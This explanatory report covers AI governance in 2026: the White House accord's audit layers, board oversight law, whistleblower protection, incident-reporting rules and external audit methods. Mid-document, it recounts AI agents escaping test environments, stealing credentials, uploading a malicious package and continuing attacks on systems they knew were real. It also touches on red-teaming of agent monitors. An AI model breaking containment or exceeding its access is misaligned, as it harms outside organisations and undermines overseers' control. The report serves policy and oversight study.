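On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Later government statements list Musk's company as SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

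The accord followed several incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments.

The commitments take up about a page. Each company promises four "layers" of controls and audits, which resemble the three lines model with an external auditor and a board committee added. The original text contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House published the deadlines in the table. The wording of the layers comes from webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), and the dates come from The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external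 auditor* and from Stan.

| Layer | What the company promises | Nearest place in the three lines model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | To monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to prevent unintended hacking | First line, with some second-line work | Plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
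| Internal team | To make sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Third line if it reports independently to the board, otherwise second line | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | To have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Outside the three lines | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | To receive reports from the control teams and from both internal and external auditors, and to make sure that problems get fixed | The board, to which the third line reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

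The role of the second layer, the internal team, is ambiguous. The accord refers elsewhere to "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the team is meant to be a third line, but the team must also make sure that problems get fixed. If it designs the repairs itself, it will later audit its own work. A company could avoid this by having the team report problems and check the repairs while the engineers carry them out.

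The deadlines also require the companies to hire an auditor a month before they must have minimum standards for their controls, so at first the auditor may have no agreed standards to check against. This may do little harm if the auditor helps expose gaps early, but it would matter more if a company presented the hiring as evidence that its controls worked.

#### What the accord leaves out

The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit and doesn't require a company to publish the auditor's findings. It has no provision for insurance or other money to compensate people who are harmed. The board committee must make sure problems get fixed, but the accord doesn't explicitly give it the power to stop a release. The accord also doesn't define "independent", so a company could choose directors with close ties to its executives.

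Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The task force that oversees the accord has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He may allow the industry to set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026). Trump has also considered a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026).

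The signatories accept that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Existing law could make the promises partly enforceable. California's SB 53 requires a large provider's safety framework to describe the internal governance used to implement it. If a company includes its new audit team and board committee in that framework and then ignores them, the state can seek a penalty. A company that falsely advertises its compliance could also face a consumer deception claim, like the ones that state attorneys general have brought against OpenAI.

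### Safety committees at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI already has a committee similar to the one the accord describes. In September 2024 it announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman, who had sat on an earlier version of the committee, was no longer a member.

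The announcement said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. OpenAI strengthened this power when it restructured in October 2025, under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee now belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and it can require safety measures, including halting a release.

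Much of what OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sees has passed through management first. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and company leaders decide whether to accept it. The committee can ask for more information and review the decision, but it has to know there is something to ask about. Its members also overlap with the company's leadership. When OpenAI restructured, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

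Anthropic instead has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in the company who can appoint and remove some of its directors. In 2023 Anthropic said the trust would have five trustees, and that the share of the board they appoint would grow to a majority within about four years. The trustees have included Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. In May 2025 the trustees appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to the board.

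Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no direct power to stop a model's release. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and had to share that decision with the board and the trustees before going ahead. Trustees who disagreed could object and could eventually replace directors, but the model might be released before they did so. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case its experiment with the Trust went wrong, but it also limits how far the Trust can resist investors.

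The Trust is not a committee of the board, so it does not provide the accord's fourth layer by itself. OpenAI's committee comes closer to doing so, although it formally belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. At Google DeepMind, executives chaired the main safety council that Schuett described, and it dealt mostly with the company's ethics principles, so it was not independent oversight in the accord's sense either.

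### Directors' duty of oversight

Company law gives directors a reason to take these committees seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty to oversee the company's compliance and its most important risks. The duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to settle allegations of illegal payments to doctors.

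Directors can breach their duty of oversight by making no real effort to set up a system that brings important problems to the board, or by setting one up and then knowingly ignoring its warnings. The claimant has to show bad faith, which in practice means that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. A poor decision or ordinary carelessness is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this possibly the hardest kind of claim to win in company law.

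Two later cases made it somewhat easier to sue directors for poor oversight when safety is central to the business. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about contamination, although managers had received alarming test results. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. In 2021 another Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. That case settled for $237.5 million.

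A frontier AI company would struggle to argue that safety is a side issue. According to Basu, Anthropic warned investors in a leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A board with no way to hear about those risks would closely resemble Blue Bell's.

The accord's committee would help directors defend themselves by showing that they had set up a reporting system. It would also create evidence against them if they ignored what it was told, because they could no longer say they didn't know that a control doesn't work once an auditor had told the committee.

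The duty still has large gaps as a form of AI accountability. Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any money normally goes to the company and not to the people it hurt. Delaware courts have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk when the company broke no law. The new state laws on frontier models may narrow this gap, since they add safety rules that AI companies must follow. The duty also depends on where a company is incorporated, which can change. SpaceX, for example, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

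### Protection for staff who raise concerns

A committee may never hear about a problem if employees are afraid to report it. California's SB 53 specifically protects employees of frontier providers whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, the serious events that providers must report to the state. An engineer on an unrelated team would have to rely on more general laws.

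A protected employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. The company may not punish the employee for the report or use a confidentiality agreement to prevent it.

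Large providers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on its investigation and response. It must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but must withhold a report from any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. A concern can therefore reach the board even if the employee's manager wants to suppress it.

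An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a concern can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives.

Employees in New York and Illinois can use those states' general whistleblower laws, which protect some reports about dangers to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

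Schuett suggests internal audit as a contact for employees who want to raise concerns but don't trust their managers, because it is independent of management and can keep sensitive information inside the company. If the auditors aren't independent in practice, though, an employee who goes to them might alert the executives involved.

A channel also achieves little if executives don't act on what they hear. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day companies signed the accord that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

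### The dismissals at OpenAI

Two days later, on 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute was partly about METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

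*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

The researchers deny that they mishandled sensitive information. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

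OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders cannot judge who is right or whether dismissal was proportionate. The company may be unable to explain in detail without revealing the information it wants to protect. An AI company has good reasons to control information about its models and security, and a safety researcher can break a legitimate rule.

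On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. Even if OpenAI was justified in dismissing the researchers, this fear could reduce what its committees learn from staff.

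The case also exposes a gap in SB 53, which does not list outside evaluators such as METR among its recipients. The statute's specific protection would not normally cover an employee who took a concern to one, even if the company had hired it. The external auditors that the accord requires will depend on staff who can speak to them frankly. A company could reduce the risk by agreeing in writing, before an audit starts, what its employees may tell the auditor and who will settle disputes about confidential material.

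## Incident reports and the outside bodies that receive them

An employee who raises a concern often takes a personal risk. A reporting law instead requires the company to tell a public body about a serious incident. How much the public body learns depends mostly on how the law defines an incident. In the summer of 2026, AI models under test hacked into the systems of real companies, but California officials concluded that their state's law did not require the best-known case to be reported.

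### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier providers to report a "critical safety incident". Illinois closely followed the other two states' definitions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. The text from the Illinois General Assembly lists four kinds of event:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to a death or injury.
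2. A catastrophic risk, in the narrow sense described earlier, materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control over a frontier model causes a death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the fourth kind covers a warning sign, and the others require actual harm. A company whose model weights were stolen would therefore have nothing to report under the first heading until somebody got hurt. The poisoning of the Chicago tenant probably wouldn't count either. She was injured, but the repair agent made a bad judgement within its ordinary job, which is hard to describe as a loss of control.

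The company decides first whether an event qualifies as a reportable incident. Members of the public can also file reports, but they rarely have the evidence, and the agencies may choose whether to review what they send.

### Deadlines and recipients

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
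| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours from having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |
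| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Nothing by default |
| EU code of practice, most advanced general-purpose models | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing by default |

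All three states also require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

When a deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the state's limit as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts from the day the company discovers it. A company could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers and engineers have finished investigating. Illinois leaves less room for that argument, because its 72 hours begin once the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's text mentions both a determination and a reasonable belief, but does not specify which applies if they fall on different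 days.

A report to a state can be very short. It needs the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. None of the three laws requires logs or an analysis of the cause.

The agencies must review companies' reports and can pass them to other parts of government, but the reporting sections give the agencies no power to enter a company, demand its records or halt a model. A large provider that fails to report can face a penalty, which the attorney general has to seek in court.

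Reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already runs a confidential online portal, and its first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California. The summary must be anonymised and aggregated. With so few frontier providers, even a vague description might identify the company, so the agency may feel it has to omit most of the useful information.

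### The European rules

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" and sets a lower threshold. One death is enough, and so is serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment. The term also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A hiring program that illegally rejected older applicants could therefore trigger a report.

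For high-risk systems, the provider reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Before reporting, it must not alter the system in a way that could interfere with finding the cause. A deployer, such as a hospital, that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authority, whereas the American laws place no reporting duty on deployers. These European duties will matter mainly from December 2027, when the first postponed high-risk rules take effect.

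Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must already report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets fixed deadlines for the companies that signed it. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, their reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement, the harm and the root cause. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. They must also look for incidents in press coverage, research papers and public databases. Meta refused to sign, so it has to find its own way to meet the Act's general duty.

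The European Commission can do more with a report than the American states can. It can request documents, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

Hugging Face, the victim in the best-known case, was the first to report it. In mid-July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement. The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told any federal agency.

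On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during a test with reduced safeguards. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, urging the company to share far more so that others could learn from the attack. Hugging Face then published a 23-page report, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post at the same time (Fortune, 2026). By then, according to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database, it was clear that the agent had also hacked accounts at other companies. METR published its detailed account in late August, about six weeks after Hugging Face's first announcement.

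OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

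- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data, and it carried on after recognising that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
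- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, which might have stayed unknown without the review.

Reports about Meta and Google followed, with CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) in August and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) in September. Both companies confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. Anthropic had also disclosed a fourth case of its own by 9 September.

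### Whether the law required a report

California's law was the only one of the three in force. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But LawAI, a legal think tank, says it is "far from clear" whether the hack qualified under the three states' definitions.

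Only the fourth kind of incident could apply, since nobody was reported dead or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's agents did get around its controls by exploiting an unknown software flaw, but that counts only if they used deception against OpenAI and the escape showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is also debatable whether the exception for tests applies, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking but presumably not to provoke an escape.

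Anthropic's cases are easier to exclude because its models used a connection that was already open, and the company found no deliberate attempt to escape. The New York and Illinois laws would probably have led to the same result had they been in force, because they use the same definition.

The European code fits the break-ins better because it requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But a company could argue that a few hundred rows of exposed data are not serious enough to report.

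If Anthropic's cases had qualified for reporting under the state laws, California would have given the company until 8 August to report them, nine days after it went public. The 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois would have expired around 27 July, the day Anthropic told the victims. No deadline would have helped between April and late July, because the company did not yet know what its models had done.

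### Widening the definition and sorting the reports

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require providers to monitor them for serious incidents. Such monitoring could have caught Anthropic's break-ins months earlier. But OpenAI would define an incident as conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition might exclude a case KQED describes, in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

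Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake in 2024 when he vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously, without being asked, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured.

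A wider definition would bring in more reports, many about minor incidents, and an emergency agency with few AI specialists would have to sort them. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat this sorting as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and conclude that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, so its advice may have some influence there. Another has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI.

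The agency has to sort reports differently for gathering evidence than for responding to emergencies. A report of a model that is still attacking other companies needs a phone call within the hour. A badly configured test may be harmless by itself but important if three companies use the same contractor. To notice the pattern, the agency needs technical details that a "short and plain statement" will often omit.

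It also needs to warn the companies that could fix the same fault. The three laws let agencies forward reports to other parts of government, but do not expressly provide for sending them to other AI providers. Anthropic found its break-ins because OpenAI had made its incident public. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with California, Anthropic might not have looked.

### Flaw reports from outside researchers

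Outside researchers often find a dangerous weakness before it causes an incident. In 2023, one group discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly could make it produce personal information from its training data. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, a common practice in software security.

Researchers who look for flaws in AI systems have less protection than people who look for ordinary software bugs. A provider's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, which safety researchers need to test. The provider can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but it's unclear whether that covers someone testing a chatbot for racial bias or harmful medical advice.

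*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed three changes. Researchers would submit a standard report that describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and would follow agreed rules of conduct. Providers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, not just security holes, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A shared body would pass each report to everybody affected. This last step matters because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its competitors' models too, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

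A provider's promise binds only that provider, which can interpret "good faith" narrowly or withdraw the promise later. A statute would give stronger protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, supported safe harbours for outside evaluators, but the legislature did not include one in the law.

Open reporting channels also attract bad reports. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports after receiving many worthless ones written with AI. A shared body for AI flaws would need funding for staff to reproduce the reported flaws before forwarding the reports. Some flaws also have no quick fix. If a provider still cannot block a method of getting weapons advice from its model after 90 days, publishing that method could be dangerous.

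### Public incident databases

Anyone can read the main incident databases, which makes them useful to journalists, researchers and the companies that must search them under the European code. The AI Incident Database, online since 2020, groups press articles about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news stories and uses AI to summarise them.

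These bodies' incident counts are a poor measure of how often AI causes harm. The OECD's monitor has one entry for Anthropic's three break-ins from July, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), and another from September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The second adds the company's response, but counting entries would give two incidents, while Anthropic had described three.

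Missing incidents are a bigger problem than duplicates. A database built on press reports cannot include events that nobody noticed, and it will usually miss those that companies settled in private. A job applicant whom a program wrongly rejected may never learn that AI was involved. Famous companies also attract more coverage than obscure ones. A rise in entries could reflect more accidents, more journalists or more people using AI. None of the databases records how many times people used a system without trouble, which an insurer would need to know to estimate the odds of a loss.

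### Lessons from aviation

Aviation offers a well-tested alternative. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules and punishes violations, while NASA runs a confidential reporting system and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents.

The reporting system followed a 1974 crash in which a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

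The FAA first tried to collect incident reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

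The Safety Board investigates accidents to find their causes and recommends changes, but it cannot punish anyone. Courts cannot admit its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue and use much of the factual evidence its investigators gather, so separating investigation from blame does not prevent compensation.

Confidential reporting would suit individual AI engineers fairly well. Someone who left a test environment connected to the internet is more likely to admit it if the admission won't end their career. It would suit AI companies less well. NASA's system protects pilots, not airlines, and it can keep a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of them. If a state waived penalties for any failure that a company reported, the company could save money on containing its models and then avoid punishment by reporting the failures. The FAA can also be lenient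 towards honest mistakes because it has the power to ground an airline. No American agency has a comparable established power over frontier models.

The case for an independent investigator is stronger. In July Anthropic described its break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. By September the company had judged the behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less flattering conclusion, but outsiders had to rely on its willingness to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked METR for an outside review, but METR had no legal right to the evidence, and another company could choose not to invite it.

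The United States tried something similar for computer security in 2022, when the government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled partly on the Safety Board. The new board published a blunt report in 2024 on security failures at Microsoft, but it could not compel companies to hand over evidence, and its members included technology executives. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. An investigator of AI accidents would need a legal right to company records and enough independence to finish an inquiry even if the government or the industry wanted it stopped.

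## How an external audit of an AI provider works

An external auditor usually starts work before anyone has reported a failure, and the AI company holds most of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues concluded that auditing that fully met their definition did not yet exist in frontier AI at the end of 2025, although they counted a few recent reviews as early examples of the lowest level in their scheme.

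### Evaluations, compliance audits and certificates

People use the word "audit" for three kinds of work that answer different questions.

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator gives the model tasks, such as finding a security hole, and scores the results. In September 2026, for example, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research. METR (2026) stated that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

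A compliance audit checks whether the company did what a law or its own safety framework requires. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon and a named safety officer has signed the decision. An evaluator could measure how many requests the filter blocks, but a compliance auditor would also want the company's test records and the date of the signature. A company can fail such an audit because it skipped a step, even if its model is harmless, or pass and still release a dangerous model because its framework is weak.

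To certify a company, an auditor checks whether it has a working system for managing its AI. The main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. It also lists 38 controls, and the company must explain which it applies and why it leaves out the rest. The standard does not limit what a model may be able to do.

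The certifying body first reviews the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. It returns every year for a shorter check and repeats the full audit after three years. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for certifying bodies, including what their auditors must know about AI.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers its management system and is not a finding that its models are safe. A management system can meet the standard and still let a mistake through, so the break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026 don't prove that the certifier did a bad job.

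### Scope and criteria

An audit starts with its scope, meaning the models, teams, risks and period that the auditor will examine. If the scope is too narrow, the auditor can be right about the part and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one:

- The auditor examines the best-known product while a riskier model is running inside the company.
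- The company changes the product's settings after the audit.
- The auditor finds each component safe, but the danger comes from the way they work together.
- The auditor checks the security of the public product but not of the servers that store the model's weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the company's safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because records of computing use can reveal a large training run that the company did not disclose.

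The proposed audits would cover four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security failures, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or self-harm. According to the proposal, the California and New York laws leave out the last group, so an audit of compliance with those laws alone would not cover it.

The auditor also needs criteria for judging the evidence. These can come from a statute, a technical standard or the company's own promises. The 99% filter is easy to audit because the company has named a number. If it had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the auditor would have to decide what is appropriate or accept the company's view. According to Brundage and colleagues, no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough to settle such questions. They suggest that auditors write down their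 questions, measurements and pass marks before seeing any results, as many scientists do, so that nobody can change the pass marks afterwards.

### What different kinds of access permit

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the best-known argument for deep access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an auditor can send the model queries and read its answers, much as a customer does. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal calculations and retrain the model. Grey-box access falls between the two. Casper and colleagues also argued for "outside-the-box" access to material about the model, such as training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

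An auditor who can only query a model can prove that it gives dangerous answers, but will find it much harder to prove that it doesn't, because nobody can try every possible prompt. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, which is far quicker than guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly on a few examples. If a dangerous ability quickly returns, the company's safety training had only hidden it.

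Auditors use documents and interviews to learn what tests of the model cannot show. They might find that the company ran ten tests and published only the six with the best results, or that the safety officer signed off on the release after it had happened. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors sometimes need a version of the model without its safeguards, to find out what could happen if the safeguards failed.

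Companies reasonably worry that auditors will leak their secrets. In August 2026, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Companies and auditors can reduce the risk in several ways. Casper and colleagues pointed out that a company can run an auditor's analysis on its own servers without handing over the weights. Auditors can also work at the company's offices or on laptops that the company monitors. In company mergers, a small "clean team" often reads the most sensitive files and keeps them from colleagues who could misuse them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's test questions, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

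### Gathering and testing the evidence

The auditor now collects documents, logs and decision records, and interviews staff. The weakest evidence is the company's own statement that something happened. In the filter example, a good auditor would choose several past releases, rather than let the company choose them, and follow each one from the first test to the signature. Separate interviews with the engineers and the safety officer would help show whether the written procedure matches what people do.

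The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes several ways the auditor can test the company's technical claims. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

An auditor can check a company's test results by repeating the tests with the same prompts and scoring. This is most useful when a result is surprising or falls just short of a danger threshold. The results are unlikely to match exactly, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

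An auditor can also ask whether a test measures the right thing. A model that does well on questions about pathogens may be able to help someone make a biological weapon, or it may just know a lot of microbiology. The auditor can then examine whether the results support the decision based on them. A common mistake is to treat a failure to find danger as proof that there is none.

Auditors can also run their own tests or attack the safeguards directly. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also spent three weeks doing this at OpenAI, with similar results. An auditor who only read a description of those systems would probably have missed the weaknesses.

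Auditors also have to protect their tests, because a high score means very little if the company has trained the model on the questions. To check for this, an auditor can hide a distinctive string of text in the test material and later see whether a new model can reproduce it.

### Judgement and assurance

The auditor then decides whether the evidence supports the company's claims, and how confident to be. Financial auditors distinguish two levels of confidence.

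*Reasonable assurance* means the auditor has done enough work to give a positive opinion, for example that a company's accounts are fair in all important respects. Investors get this from a yearly audit. It is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, because an audit can miss a well-hidden fraud.

*Limited assurance* takes less work. The auditor mostly questions managers and checks for figures that look odd, then reports only that it found nothing to suggest that the claim is wrong.

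For the company with the filter, an auditor giving reasonable assurance would write, "In our opinion, the company followed its release procedure." An auditor giving limited assurance would write, "Nothing we saw suggests that the company broke its release procedure," and could do so after looking at far less evidence.

A financial auditor gives an adverse opinion if the evidence contradicts the company's claim, and qualifies the opinion or declines to give one if the company withholds important evidence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow this practice and draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise, a company could get a more favorable conclusion by hiding a bad test result than by disclosing it.

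Before finishing, the auditor normally shows the company a draft so that it can correct factual errors. But the company may also persuade the auditor to soften its conclusions. A written record of the company's objections and the auditor's replies makes this easier to spot.

### The report and the follow-up

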